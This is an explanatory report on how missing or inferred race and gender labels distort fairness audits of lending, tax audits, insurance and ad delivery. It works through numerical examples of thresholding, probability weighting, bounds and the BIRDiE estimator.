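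An analyst could set a different threshold for each group. If the analyst requires only 50% for the label "Black" but still requires 80% for "white", everyone in area B is labelled Black. This raises the share of Black people labelled correctly from 37.5% to 79%, but it also labels 10% of white people Black and makes the count of Black people 25% too high. For gender labels, a platform could use a lower threshold for Black users than for white users, but only if it knew or estimated their race. The lower threshold would also produce more wrong labels, unless the platform had been underestimating its accuracy for Black users.

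Asking people to report their own race avoids the guesswork, and Dong and colleagues recommend it where possible, but self-reports still leave gaps. North Carolina asks for race when people register to vote, yet about 2.3 million of the 8.8 million people in Dong and colleagues' initial data had no self-reported race. The gap can be far larger on a platform with a voluntary survey, such as LinkedIn. An "unknown" that comes from declining to answer at least reflects the person's choice.

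A company could also show an uncertain label with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues discuss this for credit and criminal justice decisions, where decision-makers would see a yellow flag on a weak prediction. They prefer this to withholding the prediction, partly because withholding puts some groups through a different decision process more often. They are unsure whether the flag would improve decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty. An advertising report could similarly separate "probably female" from "female", though advertisers might well add the two together.

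### The case for an explicit "unknown"

The main argument for an "unknown" label is that it avoids false confidence. If an auditor's system labels Marcus white based on a 50.1% probability, nobody who later uses the label can tell how uncertain it was. If the system returns "unknown", the auditor can count the people like Marcus, look for better data on them, or report how much the results would change under different assumptions about their race. An unlabelled user also keeps a little more privacy, and may be glad not to have a guess about their race or gender on file.

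An "unknown" category makes the people in it easy to leave out. An advertiser can untick them and an auditor can drop them, and in the CFPB's data they would include at least four in ten Black applicants. Dropping them changes who remains in the analysis, which can distort a measured disparity. The category also does not help the Black residents of area C, whom the system labels wrongly but with high confidence.

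An explicit "unknown" would be more useful if outsiders knew how a system assigned it. Advertising platforms do not publish the thresholds behind their age and gender labels or, as Corpus and Koenecke note, estimates of the labels' accuracy. Meta's 50% threshold for BISG is public, but it was used to measure ad delivery by race, not to assign age or gender labels.

Even with a model's probabilities, researchers may not be able to work out the rule that leaves people unlabelled. TargetSmart's file marks some voters "Uncoded", which its documentation says means the model was not confident enough. Dong and colleagues had the probabilities for these voters, who made up about 3% of their North Carolina sample and were disproportionately people of colour. They could not find a threshold that explained the label, because some "Uncoded" voters had a probability above 90% for one group. They suspect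 that the company also checks its predictions against other data.

Google's advertisers do not see the probabilities, so if the unknown share of an audience rises from 20% to 30%, they cannot tell whether Google has less data about those users or has raised its threshold.

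## How missing labels distort a measured racial gap

When a system has no race label for some users, an auditor can drop those users, guess their race, or calculate how much they could change the result. Dropping them gives the right gap only if the unlabelled people in each racial group do as well, on average, as the labelled ones, or if the errors for the two groups cancel out. Guessing can exaggerate a gap or hide most of it, depending on the method and on what causes the gap. In one test on North Carolina voters, a common method estimated the difference between Black and white voters at less than half its true size. Newer methods do much better, but each relies on an assumption that an auditor usually cannot check without some data on race.

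### A gap that mostly disappears

Suppose a job site has 10,000 Black users and 10,000 white users, and an auditor wants to know whether both groups receive job offers at the same rate. The site has recorded the race of 6,000 of the Black users and 9,000 of the white users.

| Group | Labelled users | Their offer rate | Unknown users | Their offer rate | True rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
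| Black | 6,000 | 30% | 4,000 | 15% | 24% |
| White | 9,000 | 32% | 1,000 | 20% | 30.8% |

An auditor who drops the unknown users finds a gap of 2 percentage points. The true gap is 6.8 points.

The error in each group's measured rate is the share of the group without a label, multiplied by the difference between the labelled and unlabelled rates. For Black users this is 40% of 15 points, so the labelled rate is 6 points too high. For white users it is 10% of 12 points, or 1.2 points too high. Both groups look better off than they are, but the rate for Black users is overstated by 4.8 points more, so the measured gap is 4.8 points too small.

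A higher share of unlabelled users in one group does not by itself distort the measured gap. If the unlabelled Black users had also received offers 30% of the time, and the unlabelled white users 32%, the labelled users would have shown the right gap, even though Black users were four times as likely to be unlabelled. Missing labels can also exaggerate the gap. If the system mostly failed to label well-off Black users, and they received more offers than other Black users, dropping them would make the offer rate for Black users look lower than it was.

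The auditor cannot see the separate offer rates for Black and white users in the unknown pool, but may know the total number of users in each group and can count the 800 offers that went to the pool. If all 800 went to Black users, the overall rates would be 26% for Black users and 28.8% for white users, a gap of 2.8 points. If all 800 went to white users, the rates would be 18% and 36.8%, a gap of 18.8 points. The true gap must lie between 2.8 and 18.8 points, which rules out both a gap of zero and the 2-point gap among labelled users.

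The auditor needs both the count of 800 offers and the group totals to tell which group did better. Without the count, the gap could be anything from 20.8 points in favour of white users to 29.2 points in favour of Black users. With the count but not the totals, it could be anything from 19.9 points in favour of white users to 16.4 points in favour of Black users.

### Three kinds of missing data

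Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) applies this distinction to job applicants who can choose whether to give their demographic data to a fairness check.

Data is missing completely at random if its absence has nothing to do with the people involved, as when a server fault deletes a random tenth of the race labels. Dropping the affected users then shrinks the sample but doesn't bias the measured gap. *Co-designing for Compliance* describes this kind of missing data as nearly impossible when people choose whether to answer.

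Labels are "missing at random" if whether a label is missing depends only on things the auditor can see. Suppose half of a site's white users and a fifth of its Black users have a degree. Graduates of both races receive offers 40% of the time and everyone else 20%, so the true offer rates are 30% for white users and 24% for Black users. If 90% of graduates but only 10% of other users state their race, the rates among labelled users are 38% for white users and about 34% for Black users, and the measured gap is about 4 points instead of 6. Because the site knows who has a degree, the auditor can correct this by counting each labelled non-graduate as ten people and each labelled graduate as about 1.1.

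Labels are missing not at random if whether a user has one still depends on race or on the outcome after the auditor has accounted for everything on record. If nothing on record explains why the job site's unlabelled users received fewer offers, reweighting the labelled users will not recover the 6.8-point gap. The auditor then has to make an assumption about the unlabelled users or report a range of possible gaps.

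These categories do not reliably show whether it is safe to drop people without labels. Dropping them distorts the gap in the graduate example, even though the labels are missing at random. If race alone determines who has a label, the labels are missing not at random, but dropping people leaves the gap unchanged. Dropping people is safe when labelled and unlabelled people of the same race have the same outcomes. Their outcomes will often differ, since commercial records tend to be more complete for people with higher incomes, who are also more likely to qualify for a loan.

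The problem is easier to investigate when the missing label is gender and the auditor knows everyone's race. An auditor comparing Black women with white women will drop Denise, who has no gender label, but can still see that she is Black and whether she received an offer. The auditor can therefore check whether unlabelled Black users receive offers less often than labelled ones. This check isn't possible for users like Marcus, whose race label is missing, because the auditor can't tell which of them are Black.

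### Sorting people by a threshold

An auditor who guesses people's race with a confidence threshold will miss some Black people, as in the job site example, and label some people Black who are not. Chen and colleagues worked out how both errors affect a measured gap.

The estimated Black approval rate at a lender, say, is the average for everyone labelled Black. The true rate is the average for everyone who is Black. Both averages include the Black people whom the threshold labelled correctly, so their approval rate is a convenient starting point. Let w be the share of "Black" labels that are wrong, and m the share of Black people without the label. Then:

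- estimated rate = correct group's rate + w × (wrongly labelled people's rate − correct group's rate)
- true rate = correct group's rate + m × (missed people's rate − correct group's rate)

The bias is the first line minus the second. Chen and colleagues write it with three coefficients, but their formula simplifies to these two terms. When no label is wrong, w is zero and the formula matches the one for the job site.

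The people the threshold misses usually distort the measured gap more than the people it mislabels. In the CFPB's mortgage data, an 80% threshold missed 61% of Black applicants, and 11% of its "Black" labels were wrong. If the missed applicants had an approval rate 10 points higher than the correctly labelled ones, the estimated Black approval rate would be 6.1 points too low. A 10-point difference between the wrongly and correctly labelled applicants would shift the estimate by only 1.1 points.

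An auditor who assigns each person their most probable race, without a confidence threshold, faces the same two errors. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) treats this as a separate method, but other researchers often call both methods "thresholding".

### Weighting people by probability

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly. A person with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 towards the Black group and 0.3 towards the white group. The estimated Black approval rate is the sum of approved applicants' probabilities of being Black, divided by the same sum for all applicants. Nobody is left out as unknown, and Marcus counts half towards each group.

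This method has a single source of bias. Let B be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 otherwise, Y be 1 for an approval, Z be the proxy (such as surname and address), and p be the probability of being Black given Z. With enough data and correct probabilities, the weighted Black rate approaches E[p × E(Y | Z)] / P(B = 1), where E means an average. The true rate is E[E(BY | Z)] / P(B = 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

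bias = −E[Cov(B, Y | Z)] / P(B = 1)

The covariance is negative if Black applicants have a lower approval rate than white applicants with the same proxy (surname and address). The method gives everyone with the same proxy the same weights, so in this case it overestimates the Black approval rate and underestimates the gap. If Black applicants have a higher approval rate than white applicants with the same proxy, it overestimates the gap. It is unbiased if approval does not depend on race among applicants with the same proxy.

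For two groups, the error in the gap can also be written as −E[p(1 − p)d] / (P(Black) × P(white)), where p is the proxy's probability that a person is Black and d is the white rate minus the Black rate among people with the same proxy. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but less than 0.05 when p is 5%, weighting misses more of the gap among people like Marcus, whose race is uncertain. This is a bigger problem for measuring how Black people are treated, because BISG is less certain about them than about Hispanic or Asian people.

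In an example that compares the methods, a richer neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black loan applicants, and a poorer one has 30 white and 70 Black. An auditor who knows only where people live can either label everyone in the richer area white and everyone in the poorer area Black, or give each applicant a weight of 0.7 for the area's majority race and 0.3 for the other.

| What affects approval | Approval in richer area (white, Black) | Approval in poorer area (white, Black) | True gap | Threshold | Weighting |
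|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Area, with Black applicants favoured | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Area, with white applicants favoured | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Race only | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |

Chen and colleagues use the first two cases to explain why thresholds exaggerate gaps, and the other two are variations on them. The threshold in effect compares the two neighbourhoods, so it exaggerates the gap when approval depends mainly on where people live. Weighting is exactly right in that case. When approval depends on race alone, both methods badly underestimate the gap, so a lender that treated Black applicants worse than their white neighbours could look almost fair. Weighting shows only 6.4 of the 40 points.

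### Tests on mortgages and insurance

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Lenders have to record mortgage applicants' race, so the researchers could calculate the true gaps. The public data contains no surnames, so they predicted race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract.

The threshold method underestimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but was accurate for white applicants, so it exaggerated the gaps. Black applicants in heavily Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, and the method labelled mainly those in heavily Black tracts as Black. A stricter threshold made this worse. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applications without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

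Weighting underestimated the gaps instead. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black neighbours, and the theory predicts an underestimate in that case.

The lower threshold gave an estimate closer to the true gap, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this. White people whom the threshold wrongly labelled Black had higher approval rates than their Black neighbours, which partly offset the error from the missed Black applicants. The two errors might not offset each other at another lender, and a proxy that included surnames would miss different people.

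Studies that used names have found errors in both directions. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, two mortgage studies found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, while Greenwald and colleagues found that it understated gaps in loan approval compared with race judged from images. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error of up to 43% for the small-business loans that Greenwald and colleagues studied.

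*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* also tests the effect of using guessed race in a regression. It linked about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age group and gender. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters based on self-reported race, and $3.42 higher based on each voter's most probable race according to BIFSG.

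BIFSG's labelling errors depended on the racial mix and wealth of the ZIP code, which also affected premiums. About 22% of the voters it labelled Black were white, and it labelled about 32% of Black voters white. If these errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race, mixing the groups would have reduced the gap to $1.71. Even after controlling for age, gender and three measures of local prosperity, guessed race still overstated the gap, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 using reported race.

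The insurance data resembles the "area only" case in the table, because two people of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code always have the same premium. An overestimate is therefore unsurprising. The result would not apply to an insurer whose prices also differed by race within a ZIP code.

### Bounds from two datasets

An auditor often has outcomes and race in separate datasets, such as a lender's files and the census, both of which include addresses. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that such datasets, however large, generally cannot determine the racial gap in outcomes. Their method instead calculates every gap consistent with both datasets, an approach called partial identification.

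In the "race only" case, the auditor knows that 30 of the 100 applicants in the richer area are Black and that the lender approved 68 of the 100. Anywhere from none to all 30 of the Black applicants could have been approved. In the poorer area, 70 applicants are Black and 30 are white, and the lender approved 52 in total. At most 30 of those 52 can be white, so at least 22 must be Black, and all 52 could be.

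Across both areas, then, the lender approved between 22 and 82 of the 100 Black applicants. It approved 120 people in total, so it approved between 38 and 98 of the 100 white applicants. The gap could be anywhere from 76 points in favour of white applicants to 44 points in favour of Black applicants. The true gap of 40 points is inside this range, but the auditor cannot tell which group did better.

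If a share p of an area's applicants are Black and the lender approves a share r, the share of applicants who are both Black and approved is at least the larger of 0 and p + r − 1, and at most the smaller of p and r. Adding up these limits over all areas gives the range. The range shrinks to a single number only if the proxy perfectly predicts either race or the outcome. In the "area only" case, for example, everyone in one area is approved and nobody in the other, so the range contains only the true gap of 40 points.

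The bounds require no assumption about how race and outcomes are related, only that both datasets describe the same population, but they can be very wide. Kallus and colleagues tested them on 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000, using county, income or both as the proxy. Every range contained the true gap for its group, including the gap between Black applicants and everyone else. But all of the ranges also included zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed them.

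Better proxies helped in a second test, on an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Kallus and colleagues asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Using patients' genetic variants and current medications as proxies, they could conclude that it did this more often for Black patients than for other patients. They still could not tell whether it did so more often for Black patients than for white patients.

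County is a crude proxy for race, so an auditor with surnames and exact addresses should get a narrower range for mortgages. That range might still be too wide to use, as a study of US tax audits found. Later work has adapted the approach to other kinds of incomplete data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate datasets with limited overlap to estimate and bound fairness measures.

### Two estimates on either side of the truth

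The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. To find out whether it audits Black taxpayers more often, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. They first tried the bounds from Kallus and colleagues, which could not show whether Black taxpayers were audited more or less often. They then added an assumption that gave much narrower bounds.

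Their method compares the weighted estimate, which uses probabilities from BIFSG, with a second estimate that comes from fitting a straight line to audits against the probability of being Black and extending it from 0% to 100%. In the "race only" case above, approval falls from 68% to 52% as the probability of being Black rises from 30% to 70%. A fall of 16 points over a 40-point range means the full line falls by 40 points, which is the true gap.

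The straight line fails when the proxy affects the outcome for reasons other than race. In the "area only" case, it gives an impossible gap of 250 points. Elzayn and colleagues express the two biases as follows, where D is the true difference between Black and non-Black audit rates, b is the predicted probability, B is actual race and Y is whether the IRS audited the return:

- weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
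- straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same predicted probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher predicted probability more often. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the straight-line estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If the covariances have opposite signs, the estimates are either both too high or both too low. In the neighbourhood example where the lender favours Black applicants, the true gap is 10 points, but the weighted estimate is 18.4 and the straight-line estimate is 115.

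Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for other taxpayers. The average audit rate was about 0.5%, so Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The gap was about 2 to 3 points among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, and 0.10 to 0.18 points among those who did not.

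The researchers checked the assumption by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter file. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed the credit. Data from six other states gave similar results. For people who did not claim the credit, the sign of the second covariance was unclear, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the straight-line estimate. The upper limit of 0.18 points for that group may therefore be too low.

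The main weakness of this check is that it depends on another set of linked records. The researchers used names and addresses to find a unique match for 47% of records, and people who move often are probably harder to match. They reweighted the matched taxpayers to resemble the whole country in other respects, but this would not remove a difference in audits between people who can and cannot be matched. That difference would have to be large to reverse the main result.

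### Using surnames to find the gap

The BIRDiE method of McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), described in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, instead assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and are alike in other recorded ways. For example, a white voter named Smith should be as likely to register as a Democrat as a white neighbour named Thomas.

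Suppose that, in one area, 20% of people with one surname are Black and 80% of people with another are. Everyone else is white. If 46% of the first group and 79% of the second are registered Democrats, there are two equations:

- 0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × white rate = 46%
- 0.8 × Black rate + 0.2 × white rate = 79%

The solution is 90% for Black voters and 35% for white voters, a gap of 55 points. If the surnames were equally common, weighting would produce a gap of only about 20 points, because it assigns the same registration rate to Black and white people who share a surname.

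Real data has thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknown rates. Solving them directly can produce impossible answers, such as a rate above 100%. BIRDiE fits a statistical model that keeps the rates between 0% and 100%, and one version shares information between areas to prevent erratic estimates in places with few Black residents.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a random sample of one million North Carolina voters. The outcome was registration as a Democrat, which was 54.6 percentage points more common among Black voters than among white voters.

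| Method | Estimated gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reported race (true gap) | 54.6 |
| Weighting | 24.1 |
| Most probable race | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each area | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, information shared between areas | 48.5 |

Both older methods performed especially badly for Black voters, and BIRDiE was much more accurate. All the methods had fairly small errors for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. Party registration is a hard test for weighting, because Black and white neighbours with the same surname often belong to different parties. BIRDiE's improvement might be smaller for an outcome that depends mostly on where people live.

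The researchers needed to know the true gap, so they also dropped the voter records that listed no race or did not match the commercial voter file they used, about 22% of the total. The results therefore do not show how well BIRDiE works for the people whose records are hardest to link.

Using census blocks instead of counties raised the share of voters whose race BISG predicted correctly from 76.2% to 79.6%, but only slightly improved the estimates of party registration. McCartan and colleagues conclude that calibration matters more than precision. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* also relies on a condition similar to calibration. It obtained better estimates of gaps in home loans and voter data after adding contextual information to the race predictions.

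BIRDiE's assumption is wrong if people's names affect how others treat them. For example, if an employer rejects applicants because their surnames sound Black, surname is related to the outcome even among Black applicants in the same area. Weighting may work better in that case. If the employer sees only a name, an address and a few other details, and the auditor uses all of them to predict race, then race can affect the decision only through those details. The same is true of an algorithm if the auditor has all its inputs.

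An auditor can partly test the assumption by grouping surnames by origin. In North Carolina, some surname groups differed in party registration even after the researchers accounted for race and location, but most of the correlations between surname group and registration were only about 0.01. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average.

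McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to about 17 million tax returns for 2019. They estimated that 6.5% of Black taxpayers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 10.6% of white taxpayers. Among those who claimed it, the average deduction was $9,700 for Black taxpayers and $13,500 for white taxpayers. Unlike the voter estimates, these results cannot be checked against the true figures, because the tax data does not include race.

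Researchers have since used BIRDiE with other sources of race predictions. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses lists of names associated with each group instead of census figures on how common each surname is within each race. In Florida and North Carolina, it performed as well as ordinary BISG.

### When "no significant disparity" means too few labels

Missing labels also make an estimate less precise. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups is

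1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with labels. The smaller group usually contributes most of the uncertainty.

Suppose the job site had only 1,000 Black users and 1,000 white users, with the same rates and shares of missing labels as before. The labelled users would show a gap of 2 points with a margin of error of 4.8. That range includes zero, so an auditor would report "no significant disparity". If the auditor knew everyone's race, they would find a gap of 6.8 points with a margin of 3.9, which is clearly different from zero.

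Even if labels are missing completely at random, having too few can hide this gap. If the smaller job site had labels for a random 6% of its users, roughly the share at LinkedIn, the auditor could compare only 60 Black users with 60 white users. The margin of error would be about 16 points, so the auditor would detect the 6.8-point gap only about 13% of the time. Labelling every white user would reduce the margin only to about 11 points, because there would still be just 60 labelled Black users.

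A large sample reduces random error but does not remove the bias caused by missing labels. With 10,000 users in each group, the gap among labelled users is 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. That result is statistically significant and looks precise, but its interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points excludes the true gap of 6.8 points.

An ordinary margin of error is calculated as if guessed labels were correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty they add. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) finds that turning probabilities into labels distorts estimates and makes confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) proposes a "dual bootstrap" to account for uncertainty in the race predictions as well as in the outcomes. When Elzayn and colleagues applied it to tax audits, their estimates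 became only slightly less precise. Their sample was very large, however, and a single lender's estimates could lose more precision.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that a model can make different recommendations when its developer changes only the random seed, the number that starts its random choices. The paper therefore compares the effect of removing race and sex labels with the difference between two runs that have complete labels but different seeds. If changing the seed has just as large an effect, a change after removing labels is weak evidence that the missing labels caused it.

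*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's audit of its own software, which helps health insurers decide whether to approve treatment in advance. When the company dropped records marked "Unknown", the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status hardly changed, but the confidence intervals for race became wider. The company attributes this to limited data rather than a real change in the gap. That is reasonable, but such wide intervals also mean the analysis could have missed a real gap between racial groups.

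## Auditing ad delivery when labels are missing or inferred

Advertising platforms do not report the race of the people who see an ad, so outside auditors need another source. The most reliable audits take race from state voter lists, which excludes everyone who is not on one. Inferring race would let auditors test more people, but wrong labels can make real skew look smaller. In one worked example, they reduced the measured skew by two-thirds. Advertisers who want to reach men and women equally have a similar problem with users of unknown gender. A state agency that included these users in its Google ads divided its spending more evenly between men and women, but the share of men among those who saw the ads hardly changed.

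### Testing a platform with pairs of ads

Ad delivery skew occurs when a platform shows an ad to demographic groups in proportions the advertiser did not choose. Skew in a single ad is not enough to show that the platform's algorithm is responsible. If men see a job ad more often than women, the algorithm may have favoured men, more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more for women's attention. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) found that budget alone could change who saw an ad on Facebook. The same ad, aimed at the same people, reached an audience that was over 55% male with a very low budget and under 45% male with a high one.

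Auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience but different content, so competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads equally. Imana and colleagues describe this as the only known way for outsiders to isolate the algorithm's role.

Ali and colleagues ran job ads with identical targeting and found that they reached very different audiences. The audience was 72% white and 90% male for lumber jobs, 75% Black for taxi jobs, and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs.

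Users' reactions could explain some of this, since a platform may stop showing an ad to women if few women click on it. To test for another cause, the researchers made the images in some ads more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered the ads to different audiences depending on the hidden image, so it was probably using the image itself to predict who would be interested.

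A paired test measures only the difference between two ads. If a platform underdelivers both ads to Black users to the same extent, the auditor will find no skew.

### Using location to find race

Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains how auditors use location to infer race. They divide North Carolina's media markets into two sets. They select only Black voters in the first set and only white voters in the second from the state's voter list, and upload both groups as the audience for the ads. If Facebook reports that someone in the first set of markets saw an ad, the auditors count that person as Black.

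Suppose the auditor uploads Black voters from Charlotte and white voters from Raleigh. If 600 people in Charlotte and 400 in Raleigh see an ad, its audience is 60% Black. A Charlotte voter who sees the ad on a trip to Raleigh would count as white, but this should be rare enough to make little difference.

A bigger risk is that location affects the results. If an ad for a taxi job interests people in Charlotte more than people in Raleigh, whatever their race, the result will look like racial skew. An auditor can check for this by swapping the cities and running the ads again. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) repeated its tests on random subsets of the voter lists, which helps show that a result does not depend on one group of people. According to Corpus and Koenecke, that audit found that ads for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black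 users than white users.

### People who never enter the test

Voter lists are a good source of race labels in states that record race, because voters report their own, but most states do not record it. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) used voter records from New York and North Carolina, and only North Carolina's included race. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) combined records from every state where voters report their race, which still leaves out most of the country.

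These audits never test Marcus, whose state's voter file does not include race. They also miss people who are not registered to vote, including all noncitizens, and registered voters whose uploaded name and address the platform cannot match to an account. As with Experian, matching may fail more often for Black voters.

Denise is on a voter list that includes her race, so a Facebook audit could include her if Facebook can find her account. But a search engine she uses without logging in cannot connect her to the list.

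If Facebook shows a job ad to fewer of the listed Black voters than of the listed white voters, and the paired ad shows no such difference, the skew is real for the people on the list. It may be larger or smaller for people who are not. A platform with little data about someone may have less basis for treating them differently, or it may rely on cruder clues such as location. Auditors cannot tell which without race labels for those people.

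### How wrong labels hide skew

Inferring race from names and addresses would let auditors work in any state. Imana and colleagues studied how errors in those inferences affect a paired test.

Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 8% of Black users and 12% of white users. The auditor has a list of people labelled Black, half of whom are really white, and a list of people labelled white, 14% of whom are really Black.

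| List | Really Black | Really white | Share who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Labelled white | 14% | 86% | 11.4% |

The true gap is 4 percentage points, but the auditor measures 1.4. Each list includes people from both groups, so its rate moves towards the other group's rate. If p is the share of "Black" labels that are wrong and q is the share of "white" labels that are wrong, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − p − q), which is 0.36 in this example. The formula assumes that the platform treats mislabelled people like everyone else of their race.

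The error rates in the example are close to real ones. Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a 50% threshold. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to another group.

They then worked through an audit with 30,000 people, half of them labelled Black and half white. The platform shows each ad to about 6.5% of the audience. It treats everyone equally for the second ad, but shows the first to Black users 13% less often than that and to white users 13% more often. The auditor compares the Black share of the two ads' viewers, using the test statistic

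Z = D / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where D is the difference between the two shares, s is the Black share of all viewers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers. A value above 1.64 counts as statistically significant.

| Labels | Viewers of first ad (Black, white) | Black share, first ad | Black share, second ad | Difference | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 848, 1,102 | 43.5% | 50% | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
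| Inferred race | 976, 1,065 | 47.8% | 50% | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 544, 1,429 | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

The skew is clear when measured with true race, but an auditor using inferred race would measure only about a third of it and report no significant skew. The auditor would also believe that the audience was half Black, when only a third of the Black and white people in it were Black.

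BISG may not always perform this badly. In the car insurance test, only about 22% of the people labelled Black were white. If 25% of "Black" labels and 10% of "white" labels were wrong, the measured gap would be about 65% of the true gap.

Imana and colleagues also simulated audits with different audience sizes and BISG thresholds. The table lists the levels of skew that an auditor would detect using true race but miss using inferred race. A skew of 10% means that Black users see the ad 10% less often than they should, and white users 10% more often.

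| People targeted | 50% threshold | 70% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9–27% | 9–19% | 9–13% |
| 30,000 | 5–15% | 5–10% | 5–8% |
| 60,000 | 3–10% | 3–8% | 3–5% |
| 150,000 | 1–6% | 1–4% | 1–3% |

A larger audience or a stricter threshold makes skew easier to detect. But a stricter threshold also removes people like Marcus and leaves mostly Black people with distinctive names or in heavily Black neighbourhoods. The platform might treat them differently from other Black users.

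### Can wrong labels exaggerate skew?

Imana and colleagues proved that wrong labels make existing skew look smaller but do not create skew where there is none. They had expected that errors might also exaggerate skew. The proof assumes that the platform treats people according to their true race, whatever label the auditor gives them. They defend this assumption by noting that Meta's delivery decisions use detailed data on behaviour, which probably reflects race more closely than BISG does.

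The assumption fails if delivery depends on something that also affects the labels, such as neighbourhood. If a platform shows an ad less often in mostly Black areas, regardless of a user's race, inferred labels can exaggerate the gap, as they did with the gap in car insurance premiums.

Auditors using inferred race therefore should not conclude from a small measured skew that the true skew is small, or assume that a large measured skew is an underestimate.

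### Correcting for the errors

Most methods for correcting inferred race require data on what happened to each person. They do not work for ad delivery because a platform reports only how many people saw an ad, not which ones. Imana and colleagues developed a correction that needs only those totals and the error rates of the labels.

Let R be the share of people who would see the ad if there were no skew, and S a multiplier for Black users, so that the ad reaches a share R × S of Black users and R × (2 − S) of everyone else. In the worked example, the platform reports 976 viewers among the 15,000 people labelled Black and 1,065 among the 15,000 labelled white. With rounded error rates, this gives two equations:

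- 976 = 15,000 × R × [0.5 × S + 0.5 × (2 − S)]
- 1,065 = 15,000 × R × [0.14 × S + 0.86 × (2 − S)]

S cancels out of the first equation, because half of the people labelled Black see the ad too rarely and the other half see it too often. That leaves R = 6.5%. The second equation then gives S = 0.87, the skew the researchers put into the example. From R and S, the auditor can estimate how many of the ad's viewers were really Black or white, as in the last row of the worked example's table.

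The auditor has to get the error rates from people whose race is known. Imana and colleagues advise measuring them again for each new location, but in most states the voter file does not include race, which is why the auditor needs to infer it. Using North Carolina's error rates elsewhere could be a mistake, since BISG's errors depend on how segregated a place is.

The correction is useful for estimating the size of a skew, but an auditor probably should not use it to decide whether a skew exists. It enlarges both the difference between the two ads and the random variation in that difference. Suppose a platform treats both ads identically, but by chance people labelled Black make up 47.8% of one ad's viewers and 50% of the other's. A difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 8% of the time. The correction would turn it into a Z of 3.73, which looks like overwhelming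 evidence of skew.

When there is no real skew, a test on the corrected numbers would still find skew in more than 20% of audits at the example's error rates, instead of the intended 5%. This problem does not show up in the simulations because they appear to use average numbers, without random variation in who sees each ad. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts only for expected error, and they leave variation and tests with real ads to future work. All of these results therefore come from calculations and simulated ads.

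Using a larger audience is a safer solution. In the worked example, an auditor with inferred labels would need eight to nine times as many people to get evidence as strong as true race labels would provide.

### A state agency's search ads

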